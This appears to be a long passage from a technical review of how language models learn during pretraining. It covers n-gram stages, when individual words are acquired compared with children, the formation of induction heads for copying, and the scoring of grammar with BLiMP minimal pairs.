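These runs reached the same stages at different times, whether training is measured in steps or tokens. The GPT-2 models in the table matched word frequencies after far fewer tokens than Pythia, but after more steps. The OpenWebText models that Michaelov and colleagues studied had a quarter of Pythia's tokens per step, yet they generally entered the phases in fewer steps. Timing did not vary consistently with model size either. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 entered them later. Belrose and colleagues trained two small Pythia models with a much longer warm-up, which did not consistently change the shape of the curves.

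In Pythia, the first 256 steps are less than 0.2% of training, so the unigram and bigram stages look like a single sudden change on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, they appear as two overlapping stages. Michaelov and colleagues found that correlations with longer n-grams rose as those with shorter ones fell, with no sharp switch between them. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* showed that predictions were already moving towards the bigram distribution during the unigram stage, mostly because the two distributions are similar. Word frequency still influenced predictions late in training, when the models tested by Michaelov and colleagues gave common words more probability than their 5-gram statistics warranted.

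These are averages over many words, and the curves for individual words can be much less smooth. Pythia has only three checkpoints from step 64 to step 256, and the OLMo checkpoints start too late to add much.

### Matching n-grams and computing them

A model's predictions can match n-gram statistics even if the model doesn't compute them. Any good predictor and the 5-gram counts will both give "park" a high probability after "children played in the", because both reflect the same language.

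Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared the predictions of a 160-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories with 378 rules based on n-gram counts, including rules that skip or ignore some words. When he picked the closest rule for each prediction, it had the same top word as the model 78% of the time. A single fixed rule, which used the longest available match up to seven tokens, agreed only 56.7% of the time. Much of the higher figure therefore comes from choosing the rule after seeing the model's answer. Nguyen calls his rules descriptions rather than explanations because his method does not predict which rule will fit a new case.

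Changing the input is a better test. Early Pythia checkpoints did well on the artificial text of Belrose and colleagues, and slightly later ones did worse, as expected if they had stopped relying on simple frequencies. But after about step 1,000 the loss on this text fell again, probably because the models had begun to pick up the statistics of each passage as they processed it, a skill related to copying from earlier text. In Pythia 12B, later checkpoints predicted the artificial text better towards the end of a passage, while early checkpoints did equally well throughout. So low loss on the same text can have different causes at different points in training.

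In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for a small set of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions when all other weights except the embeddings and normalization layers were set to zero. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights produced surprisals that correlated with bigram surprisals at 0.96, compared with 0.63 for the whole model. Removing such subnetworks badly damaged fully trained models, so the subnetworks contribute to prediction.

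The subnetwork in Pythia 1B matched bigram predictions best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model did. A model can therefore keep improving its bigram computation after its output has become less like bigram predictions. However, searching for a subnetwork is itself a kind of training, and it can find bigram subnetworks even in randomly initialized models, especially those given trained embeddings. The match is weaker in untrained models, but because the search can succeed there too, finding a subnetwork is not enough to show that the model uses it.

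For word frequencies, there is more direct evidence. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied the matrix that turns a model's internal state into token scores, as He and colleagues did. They found one direction in that space whose scores closely reproduce the token frequencies of the training text. In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the direction was absent at step 0, and the error in the reproduced frequencies fell tenfold within a few hundred steps. This fits the timing seen in the models' output. The team then split each prediction into two parts:

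p(token given context) ∝ frequency(token)^λ × contribution of the context

λ sets the weight given to frequency, from 0 for none to 1 for full weight. In finished Llama models, λ started high and fell as a passage went on, but it stayed high when the tokens were shuffled. Reducing λ in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved its answers to mathematics problems, while increasing it made them worse. So the frequency component affects what finished models predict. For the early Pythia checkpoints, the evidence shows only that the frequencies are present in the weights.

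### Simple patterns or frequent ones

Image classifiers, like language models, learn simple statistics first. Belrose and colleagues edited images so that their pixel averages and correlations matched those of another category. Partway through training, classifiers often assigned the edited images to that other category, but later they mostly stopped. Researchers call this tendency to learn low-order statistics first the distributional simplicity bias.

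*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training dynamics, suggests that models may favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones. In natural data, frequent patterns also tend to be simple. Looking at when models learn n-grams cannot easily separate the two explanations, because a two-word sequence always occurs at least as often as any longer sequence that contains it.

Experiments on artificial languages allow more control. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained models on a made-up grammar with nested word categories. The models started with the broad categories rather than learning the narrow ones first and then merging them. Early in training, they treated each broad category as uniform and systematically predicted sequences that never occurred in their training data. If natural language works the same way,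 a model at the bigram stage may first learn what kind of word follows "the", and only later which words of that kind are most likely. A close match to bigram counts, averaged over many words, would not show whether the model had learned word pairs one by one or started with the categories.

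## When individual words are learned

The n-gram stages describe predictions averaged over many words, but models learn to predict some words much earlier than others. Researchers record when a model learns each word as the word's age of acquisition, a measure borrowed from child psychology.

For children, a word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of them say it. Parents mark the words their child says on a standard list, the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI), and a public database called Wordbank collects the reports. Researchers fit an S-curve to the share of children who say a word at each age and find where the curve crosses 50%. If 40% say a word at 20 months and 60% at 22 months, its age of acquisition is about 21 months. In North American English, the age of acquisition is about 20 months for "water" and 28 months for "the".

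### Working out a date for one word

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* adapted this method to models. Chang and Bergen took the 611 CDI words that were single tokens in their vocabulary and found up to 512 uses of each in text held back from training. At 208 checkpoints, they averaged the word's surprisal over these uses, and they fitted an S-curve to the averages. The word counts as learned at the step where the fitted curve crosses a cutoff:

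cutoff = (surprisal by chance + lowest surprisal the model reaches) / 2

Surprisal is measured in bits (base-2 logarithms), so each extra bit halves the probability. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, random guessing gives a surprisal of 14.9 bits. The LSTM's lowest surprisal for the word "for" was 4.4 bits, so the cutoff, halfway between the two, is 9.65 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 800. If the fitted curve crossed the cutoff at step 500 (an invented figure), the age of acquisition would be log₁₀ 500, or 2.7.

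The cutoff is halfway between two surprisals, which is not always the midpoint of the fitted S-curve. For the word "for", only the lower end of the fitted curve fell within training, and the curve's upper limit was 156,753.5 bits. Using the midpoint would put the age of acquisition at −9.6 on the logarithmic scale, a tiny fraction of the first training step.

This definition favours frequent words. Suppose "for" makes up 1% of the training text. A model that has learned only word frequencies gives it a surprisal of 6.6 bits, well below the cutoff, so "for" counts as learned before the model can use any context. A rare word such as "lollipop" stays above the cutoff until the model learns something about the contexts in which the word appears.

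### Frequency in models, concreteness in children

Chang and Bergen trained four models on novels and Wikipedia articles, 852 million tokens in all, for a million steps. Two were transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, with just under 110 million parameters each. The other two were smaller LSTMs, one processing text left to right and one (a BiLSTM) using the text on both sides of a word. They then used linear regression to predict each word's age of acquisition from five of its properties, and did the same for children. The table shows each effect after accounting for other properties, except where marked "alone".

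| Property of the word | Models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | earlier in all four; alone explains 91–94% of the variation | earlier; alone explains about 1% |
| More letters | earlier in all four | later |
| Found in longer sentences | later in GPT-2, BERT and the BiLSTM; no clear effect in the LSTM | later |
| More concrete | no clear effect | earlier |
| Lexical class | verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words in GPT-2 and the LSTM; no clear effect in the other two | nouns before verbs and adjectives, function words last |
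| All five together | explain 92–95% | explain 43% |

GPT-2 and the LSTM learn function words, such as "the" and "of", late only relative to their frequency. In the raw order, the words that all four models learned first include "the", "of", "and" and "she", and the last include "giraffe", "popsicle" and "yum". Children's first words, by contrast, include "mommy", "ball", "woof" and "yum". Children learn "if" late, although it is more frequent in speech to them than 90% of the listed words.

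The effect of word length is odd, because these models receive each word as a single token and have no information about its spelling. Chang and Bergen suggest, but did not test, that short words tend to have more meanings, which makes them harder to predict.

People rated each word from abstract to concrete. Children learned concrete words earlier, even after the regression accounted for frequency and the other properties, but the models did not. If concrete words simply appeared in easier sentences, the models should have learned them early too. But the models' training text was very different from what children hear, with sentences averaging 15 tokens, compared with 4.5 in CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children.

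Chang and Bergen also tested other cutoffs between chance and the lowest surprisal, in steps of 10%. Almost every significant effect kept its direction, so the pattern does not depend on placing the cutoff halfway. Every version still relied on surprisal in sentences where the word was correct.

### Why correct uses may give the wrong date

Measuring surprisal only where a word is used correctly can date its learning too early, because a model may give the word the same probability where it doesn't fit. Suppose two models both give "park" a probability of 0.01 after "The children played in the", which is a surprisal of 6.6 bits. After "She drank a cup of", the first model still gives it 0.01, while the second gives it one in a million. The second model distinguishes better between contexts where the word fits and contexts where it doesn't, but a test on correct uses alone would score the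 two models equally. A model cannot overpredict every word at once, because probabilities must add up to one, but early checkpoints do overpredict common words.

Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, compared nine measures. They used three sets of contexts: those where the word came next, those where another word did, and both together. For each set they calculated three quantities:

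- the average surprisal of the word
- the average surprisal with each context weighted by the model's own probabilities, so that it counts for more if the model expects the word there
- the average distance from a much stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B

The distance is the absolute difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities. If the small model gives "park" a probability of 0.01 after "a cup of" and Llama gives it 0.0001, the distance is ln 100, or 4.6. This accounts for how unsuitable the word is in each context.

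The team trained GPT-2 models with three seeds on each of three datasets: 29 million tokens of CHILDES, the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus of speech and simple writing, and a 600-million-word mixture of books, Wikipedia and subtitles. They dated a word to the first checkpoint after which its score stayed within a small fixed range until the end of training. They could not use a halfway cutoff because some measures rise and fall during training. Their rule marks when learning settles, so its dates aren't directly comparable with those from a halfway cutoff.

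Most pairs of measures gave weakly or negatively correlated learning dates. The main exceptions were the measures based on correct uses, which agreed fairly well with one another. With the largest training text, frequency alone explained 61.4% of the variation in dates from ordinary surprisal on correct uses, and all five properties together explained 61.6%. For dates from surprisal on incorrect uses, the figures were 6% and 8%.

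Ficarra and colleagues suggest that the measures that are harder to predict may capture less trivial knowledge. That is possible, but a noisy measure would also be hard to predict. Surprisal on incorrect uses gave very similar, late dates for all eight words they examined closely, which leaves little variation to explain. Their results do show that the date a model learned a word depends on the measure used. There is good reason to test incorrect uses, though the best way to get a learning date from them is unsettled. *Beyond Surprisal* (Shafiabadi and Wisniewski, 2025) similarly proposes a measure called anti-surprisal, for how well a model avoids a word where it does not belong.

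Bunzeck and Zarriess (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*. Surprisal is almost the same as the training objective, so it may reveal little about words beyond how well training is going. They tested whether models could tell real words from made-up ones. Models that read text letter by letter did this easily, but models that read ordinary tokens, which can be parts of words, struggled unless the words appeared in context. The letter-based models also learned words before grammar, while the others learned both at the same time. The order in which a model learns words and grammar may therefore depend on how developers split its text into tokens.

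### Training text, measure or missing perception

Ficarra and colleagues found no sign that training on speech to children makes models learn words in a more childlike order. Such an improvement would be expected if text written for adults caused the difference between models' order and children's. Across all nine measures and three training texts, correlations with children's ages of acquisition stayed between −0.31 and 0.31. The highest positive correlations came from BabyLM rather than CHILDES, but CHILDES is also the smallest of the three texts, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the amount.

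Two studies from 2026 make the training text an even less likely explanation. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) found that the order in which small models learn words did not help predict children's ages of acquisition once frequency, concreteness and word class were known. The study also trained models on individual children's language environments and compared them with 65 vocabulary reports from 20 children. The models helped slightly in predicting which words a child could say, but word frequency alone did slightly better, and the models no longer helped once the analysis accounted for frequency.

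The other study is about speed rather than order. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used repeated vocabulary reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He modelled the odds that a child says a word (the probability that they do divided by the probability that they don't) as follows:

ln(odds) = child's efficiency + κ × ln(age / 18 months) − difficulty of the word + constant

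If κ is 1, every month of listening counts equally and the odds grow in proportion to age, rising by 11% between 18 and 20 months. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even the lowest implies that the odds triple in those two months, so older children need far fewer exposures to learn a new word.

Frank trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of CHILDES, roughly what a child hears by the age of three. He fitted an S-curve to each word's surprisal and calculated the ratio of surprisal already removed to surprisal still to be removed. This ratio grew roughly in proportion to the amount of training data (κ of about 1). Because going through the same text up to 20 times might have hidden an acceleration, he also trained 180 separate models on amounts of text from 0.5 to 24 million words. They showed no acceleration either.

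Frank suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing improve, and because they use the language they already know to work out new words. His comparison depends on two different measures, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. A child either says a word or does not, and a yes-or-no test can make gradual learning look steep. Frank also acknowledges that parents' reports partly reflect how much a child talks.

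The measure probably also explains part of why models and children learn words in different orders. A cutoff that common words can pass just by being frequent will make models look very dependent on frequency. The children's lists record the words they say, which depend on more than what they know. A toddler who speaks in single words has more use for "no" than for "the", so "the" would not be among their first words even if they knew exactly where it belongs.

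Models and children overlap somewhat under a different measure, the surprisal of fully trained models. According to Ficarra and colleagues, a 2023 study by Portelance and colleagues found that this measure improved predictions of the ages at which children learn words. How well a model predicts a word at the end of training is different from when it learned the word. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* reports a correlation of about 0.9 between the two, but only 0.22 to 0.46 after removing the effect of word frequency.

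The models' lack of perception is the most plausible explanation for the concreteness effect. Children can see and touch a ball, while a text-only model has only sentences about it. Ficarra and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models trained on images as well as text learned words in a more human-like way. But unlike text-only models, children also have conversations, want things and are limited to short utterances, all of which could favour concrete words. Comparing children with text-only models therefore cannot isolate the effect of perception.

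### Sudden changes in single predictions

Averaging over hundreds of uses of a word also hides what happens to each one. For the five GPT-2 runs described in the previous section, Chang and colleagues tracked a million individual tokens, each in its own passage of unseen web text, over 222 checkpoints per run. The runs had different initial weights and a different order of training data. Since the curve for a single token can go up and down repeatedly, they fitted a flexible curve instead of an S-curve and recorded five things about it:

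- **Final surprisal** is the average over the last quarter of training.
- **Variability within a run** is the standard deviation of surprisal over that last quarter.
- **Age of acquisition** is the first point at which the fitted curve gets halfway from chance to its own minimum.
- **Forgettability** is the sum of all the rises in the fitted curve. If surprisal falls from 15 bits to 6, climbs to 9 and then falls to 5, the score is 3.
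- **Variability between runs** is the average squared distance between the curves for the same token in different runs.

Token frequency explained 76% of the variation in age of acquisition, and adding five other features, such as context length and part of speech, raised this only to 78%. Forgetting was much harder to predict. Frequency explained 8% of the variation, and the token's 5-gram probability added another 15 percentage points. Tokens that were more likely given the preceding four were forgotten less. The correlation between age of acquisition and forgettability was just 0.14, so tokens learned early were not much less prone to forgetting than those learned late.

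Some early ages of acquisition do not reflect learning. Tokens that were improbable given the previous four words tended to have slightly earlier ages of acquisition. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens in both the lowest 1% for 5-gram probability and the earliest 1% for age of acquisition, and found that predictions for 96% of them never improved on chance by more than 5%. Surprisal for these tokens dipped a little near the start of training, and the halfway rule counted them as acquired once it had fallen by half of that dip.

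Many tokens had sudden rises or falls in surprisal at similar points in all five runs. One example is "lane" after "fast", in a passage that had already mentioned an app tool called "fastlane". Of the 269 tokens with very high forgettability and very low final surprisal, 92% had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits from which the model later recovered.

The team compared each token's curve in one run with all the curves in another. The curve for the same token was typically closer than 99.93% of the others. That figure overstates how well the jumps match, because two curves can be close just by having the same overall level, and final surprisals correlated at 0.98 between runs. Forgettability correlated at 0.79, which is better evidence that the rises recur.

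Chang and colleagues argue that the training data at a particular step cannot cause these shared jumps, because each run had different text at that step and the mixture of text stayed the same throughout training. They conclude that some predictions become learnable only after the model has acquired other abilities. A rise in surprisal could have a similar cause. When a model starts using a new kind of information, its predictions can improve overall while getting worse for particular tokens, so "forgetting" need not mean that the model has lost knowledge.

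The argument rules out the order of the data as the cause of a jump, but not the learning-rate schedule. All five runs used the same schedule, with a warm-up that ended at step 10,000, and a change triggered by the schedule would also recur at the same step. Runs with different schedules could show whether a jump depends on the schedule or on an earlier ability. Identifying any such ability would also help. For "lane", an obvious candidate is the ability to copy from earlier in the passage, though Chang and colleagues did not test it.

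## Copying from earlier text

A name that appears once in a passage is likely to appear again. A model that can copy from earlier text can complete the name the second time, even if the name never occurred in training and so can't be predicted from n-gram statistics. To test this ability separately from other language skills, researchers use random tokens. After "A B ... A", where A and B are random tokens, a model can reliably predict B only by copying.

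A pair of attention heads can copy from earlier text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported that language models of many sizes form such pairs in a short window early in training, and that the models get sharply better at using context at the same time. This result has become a standard example of a sudden change during pretraining.

### How two heads continue "A B ... A"

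At each position in the text, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key from every position so far. Positions whose keys match the query get most of the attention, and the head copies information from them into the model's internal state at the current position.

Suppose a passage mentions the "Dursleys" twice, and the tokenizer splits the name into "Durs" (A) and "leys" (B).

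1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from every position to the one before it. At the first "leys", it adds the information that the preceding token was "Durs".
2. At the second "Durs", an induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token. Its keys carry the information that the previous-token head added, so the best match is the position that came after "Durs", which is the first "leys".
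3. The induction head copies "leys" from that position and raises its score as the next token.

Without the previous-token head, the induction head's keys would contain only each position's own token. The query would match the first "Durs", and the head would promote "Durs" instead of the token after it. Without the induction head, the previous-token head still helps with short word sequences, but the model cannot find the earlier occurrence. Improving one head therefore does little for copying until the other works, which may partly explain why the skill starts suddenly. Because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, a standard transformer needs at least two layers to copy this way.

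Pythia provides direct evidence of this link. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) measured how closely the output of each earlier head in Pythia 410M matches the input that an induction head responds to. For all three induction heads tested, the same previous-token head ranked first among 128 to 176 candidates. According to Olsson and colleagues, GPT-2 may also use a second method, in which one head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position, and another head attends to the position after it.

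### The first induction heads

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence twice and measured how much of each head's attention, during the second copy, went to the token that induction would predict. To measure the use of context, they compared the loss at two points in a passage:

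gain from context = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

In models with more than one layer, this gain rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. At a gain of 0.4, the model typically assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss briefly fell faster, producing a visible bump in the loss curve.

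Learning to copy from earlier text made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The token's surprisal rose because the models had gained an ability, which might also explain some of the "forgetting" in single-token curves.

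The snapshots show more clearly how sudden the change was in the small models than in the larger ones. The small models, with one to six layers, have a snapshot about every 50 million tokens, often enough to show a steep rise. But they trained on only 10 billion tokens, so even a change lasting 1 billion tokens would take up a tenth of the run. The larger models have about 15 snapshots each, at doubling intervals, and for most of them only the one at 4.3 billion tokens falls inside the window, so a sudden rise would look much the same as one spread over several billion tokens.

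The heads and the gain from context could also share a cause without one producing the other. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that a single head could do the work of two. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends the key at position j with the one before it:

new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. Ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little from context, but one-layer models with smeared keys showed a jump in how much they gained from context. Two-layer models with smeared keys showed this jump earlier than ordinary two-layer models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads also eliminated almost all the gain from context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that removing the heads shows only that a model needs them at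 that checkpoint, but that if changing when the heads form also changes when the skill appears, this is evidence that their formation produced the skill.

The evidence is weaker for larger models, where Olsson and colleagues could not run full removal tests. Their broader hypothesis, that induction heads account for most learning from context in models of any size, is also in doubt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that models rely mainly on a different set of heads when they learn a task from a few examples in the prompt.

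### What sets the date

The sudden rise in induction heads' scores does not seem to need a sudden change in the training text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to these heads and found that the samples were spread evenly over the run. The heads continued to develop even with 95% of the samples masked during the rise.

Induction heads form only if the training text has enough repetition. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, generated artificial text from English bigram statistics and controlled how often a repeated token A was followed by the same token B as before. When such repeated A tokens made up 10% of the text, the heads formed if B followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20%.

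They also trained GPT-2 models with different batch and context sizes, added six Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for the step at which the heads' scores begin to rise:

onset step = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

In the formula, B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the batch size means the onset comes after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens, so runs with different batch sizes generally can't match on both measures. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives an onset at about step 400, or 0.8 billion tokens. Adding model size to the formula did not improve its predictions.

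The formula's predictions correlate with the observed onsets at 0.986 when both are measured in tokens, but this is partly automatic because the token count depends on B and C. For training set-ups left out of the fit, the formula usually explained 80–90% of the variation. The Pythia checkpoints around the predicted onset are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so differences of about a hundred steps between model sizes would be hard to detect.

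### One prompt at a time, in fifty runs

A model with induction heads may still fail to copy in a particular case. Baherwani and colleagues tested individual cases with one prompt for each of four tasks. They used all ten seeds of the Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

| Task | What the model must predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | the last token of a string that it has already been given once | all ten runs succeed at 160M and at 410M; some smaller runs never do |
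| In-context repetition | "tion" after "atten-", which appeared earlier in the text | learned early, even by small models |
| Pattern completion | the next entry in a numbered list | larger models learn it earlier on average |
| Indirect object identification | "Mary", when John gives something to Mary | still missing from most runs at around the size of GPT-2 small (124M) |

A run counts as successful if its final checkpoint gives the correct token the highest probability. A binary search then finds when in training the run succeeded. On the copying prompt, models of the same size succeeded at widely different points in training. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, and more of their runs succeeded.

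Baherwani and colleagues plotted the correct token's probability for one run per task. Each sharp rise happened between two neighbouring checkpoints, so it could have taken anywhere from a few steps to 1,000.

Each of these dates depends on a single prompt, and models solve other prompts for the same task at different times. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model may learn how to copy before it learns when to do so. They compared the attention heads that mattered most for different copying prompts in Pythia 410M, using only runs that got every prompt right. Only seven of the ten runs did, although all ten had solved the main prompt. A run that "never learned to copy" may therefore have failed on only one string, and some of the spread between seeds may come from the choice of string.

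The binary search can also give a misleading date if a model returns to a wrong answer after learning the right one. Suppose a run answers correctly from step 5,000 to step 20,000, fails until step 90,000, and answers correctly from then on. The search first tests a checkpoint near step 67,000. Because the answer there is wrong, it tests only later checkpoints and returns a date near step 90,000. A run that is right for most of training but wrong at the end counts as never having learned the task. Single-token predictions in GPT-2 often get worse and then recover, and Baherwani and colleagues do not say how widely they checked for such reversals in Pythia.

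### Moving attention patterns between checkpoints

To find out what changes when a prompt starts to work, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. A head's output is the product of two parts:

head output = S × V

S is the attention pattern, the weight that each position gives to every other. V is the information available to copy from each position. The experiment ran the prompt through the later checkpoint, recorded S for one head and put it into the earlier checkpoint, leaving V and all the weights unchanged. It repeated this for every head and selected the 16 whose patterns raised the probability of the correct token most.

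The analysis left out any head whose attention to the first token had increased from every position. Such heads are turning into attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text.

Giving the earlier checkpoint the later checkpoint's attention patterns for all 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. Smaller sets of heads recovered less, so the skill depends on several heads. In the copying task, one selected head had changed from nearly uniform attention to a previous-token pattern, and another had changed to a copying pattern. The earlier checkpoint could already do most of the remaining computation once its heads attended to the right places.

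The test has limits. The team selected the heads by their effect on the same prompt used to measure recovery, so the result may look stronger than it would on new prompts. Sixteen heads are about 4% of the 384 in Pythia 410M, but a third of the 48 in the 70-million-parameter model. An attention pattern also depends on everything the later checkpoint computed in the layers below, so the result does not show that the important weight changes were in the attention heads.

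Experiments with artificial data support the idea that models are slow to acquire some skills because they must first learn where to attend. In one, a one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to compute 16 new ones, each of which depended on three of the originals. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly as the model found the right bits to attend to. Biasing its attention towards the correct positions let it learn the task smoothly and almost at once. Models with more heads also did better, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. This could help explain why larger Pythia models acquire the skill earlier in training. But the correct positions in these tasks are fixed, whereas an induction head has to find them from the content of the text.

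### Heads that join and leave

A model can keep copying while the attention heads that do the copying change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The test used 2,000 random sequences, each containing a pair "A B" and a later A. A head passed if its attention to B was at least 50 times a baseline for evenly spread attention.

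The "overlap" column compares the heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any did (the formation set) with those that passed at the end. Overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Model | Final heads | Two thirds of them detectable | Previous checkpoint tested | All detectable | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 6 billion tokens (2% of training) | 1.1 billion | 80 billion | 0.33 |
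| OLMo 1B | 3 | 10 billion (0.3%) | 2 billion | 3,048 billion (the end) | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 41 billion (0.8%) | 20 billion | 1,677 billion | 0.29 |

The differences between 6, 10 and 41 billion tokens may be due more to which checkpoints are available than to the models. The first public OLMoE checkpoint comes at 20 billion tokens, so nobody can check whether its heads formed as early as Pythia's. "Two thirds" is also imprecise for OLMoE, because two thirds of its four heads is not a whole number, and Xu's text suggests that the milestone is two heads. In a separate check on Pythia 1B, the strongest head already scored 125 at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. That is well above the threshold of 50, so the model's first head had formed by then.

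The overlaps are low for different reasons. In OLMo, one head passed the threshold at first and two more joined it later. None dropped out, so the overlap was a third. In the other two models, strong early heads also lost the pattern. The two best induction heads in early OLMoE fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1. With so few heads, one head near the threshold can change the overlap a lot, although the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu tried thresholds from 30 to 100.

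Xu then removed the heads that had lost the pattern, to test whether accuracy still depended on them. In Pythia, removing them lowered accuracy on the random sequences by 10.2 percentage points at the formation checkpoint but made no real difference at the end of training, when they had become attention sinks. OLMoE's two strongest early heads had switched to attending to the earlier copy of the current token, and removing one of them from the finished model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

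Xu concludes that this head moved to another step of the same mechanism. However, Olsson and colleagues describe such a step only for the method in GPT-2, which relies on position information that the model adds to its internal state. Llama-style models such as OLMoE handle position differently, so it is unclear how the head helps. But testing only for the induction pattern misses some heads that copying depends on.

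Xu also describes the skill as stable while the heads change, but the accuracy figures do not fit this well. If removing some heads at formation lowered accuracy by 10 points, accuracy must have been at least 10% then, compared with 4–5% at the end of training. Finished models may simply be less likely to copy from random text. Each model had only one run, so another seed might produce a different pattern of heads joining and leaving.

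### Which part is abrupt

Aoyama and colleagues found that the onset of induction heads hardly varied with model size or across three seeds of their smallest model, while Baherwani and colleagues found large differences across both sizes and seeds. The two studies date different events. Aoyama and colleagues date the first rise in the best head's score on random tokens, and Baherwani and colleagues date the point where the correct token becomes the model's top prediction in one particular prompt. A working head can raise the correct token from thousandth place to second without changing the top prediction. Even on random sequences, Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy rose slightly later than the heads' scores.

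Heads that form later could account for much of the remaining gap. The copying patterns that Baherwani and colleagues moved between checkpoints were new when each prompt began to work. In some runs, this was long after the first induction heads would have formed. Xu also found heads joining late in training.

The evidence for sudden change is therefore strongest for the formation of the first induction heads, together with the gain from context. In Pythia 1B, the head that ended up strongest scored only 3.9 at step 512, but some head had passed 100 by step 1,000, at most 0.3% of training later. Success on a single prompt can also appear abruptly, at least when checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Copying in general develops more gradually, because different prompts start to work at different times, and the heads responsible for it keep changing for most of training.

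## The order in which grammar is learned

Copying lets a model reuse text already in its context, but grammar also has to work in sentences the model has never seen. For example, the model must choose "annoy" over "annoys" after "the cats". Studies of when models learn grammar mostly use the same benchmark, and they find roughly the same order. Models learn agreement between nearby words early and links between distant parts of a sentence later. The timing is less certain, partly because a model can pass some of the tests by knowing which words are common.

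### Scoring a pair of sentences

A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ by a single edit. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, generated from templates and grouped into 12 categories. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people choose the sentence labeled grammatical 88.6% of the time.

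One agreement pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The logarithm of a sentence's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. Both sentences start with "The cats", so that part cancels. If each word is one token, the difference between the two sentences is:

margin = [ln p(annoy | The cats) − ln p(annoys | The cats)] + [ln p(Tim | The cats annoy) − ln p(Tim | The cats annoys)]

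The model passes if the margin is positive. Suppose it gives "annoy" a probability of 0.0004 and "annoys" 0.0001. The first bracket is ln 4, or 1.4. But if "Tim" is five times as probable after "annoys", the second bracket is −1.6, so the margin is negative and the model fails the pair even though it gave the right verb a higher probability. Warstadt and colleagues also tried scoring only the critical word. The two methods gave similar averages over many sets, but Transformer-XL, an older transformer, did much worse on agreement when the score included the rest of the sentence.

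Other pairs test a link across a longer distance. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", "what" stands for the thing the waiters find, so nothing needs to follow the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "find" the gap. "Brett knew that many waiters find" has a gap but no filler, so it is ungrammatical. To pass for the right reason, a model has to keep track of "what" until the end of the sentence.

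### Passing without grammar

BLiMP also has the reverse test, in which the sentence has no gap and "that" is correct. One example pairs "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad" with the same sentence using "who" instead of "that". A model that always chose "that" would score 100% on this set and 0% on the set with gaps. The table shows how close some models come to those scores.

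| Accuracy | No gap ("that" is correct) | Gap (a question word is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 83% | 18% |
| LSTM | 97% | 43% |
| GPT-2 large | 97% | 56% |
| People | 97% | 77% |

The 5-gram model averages 50% over the two sets, the same as guessing, but it would appear to have learned the rule if it were tested only on sentences without a gap.

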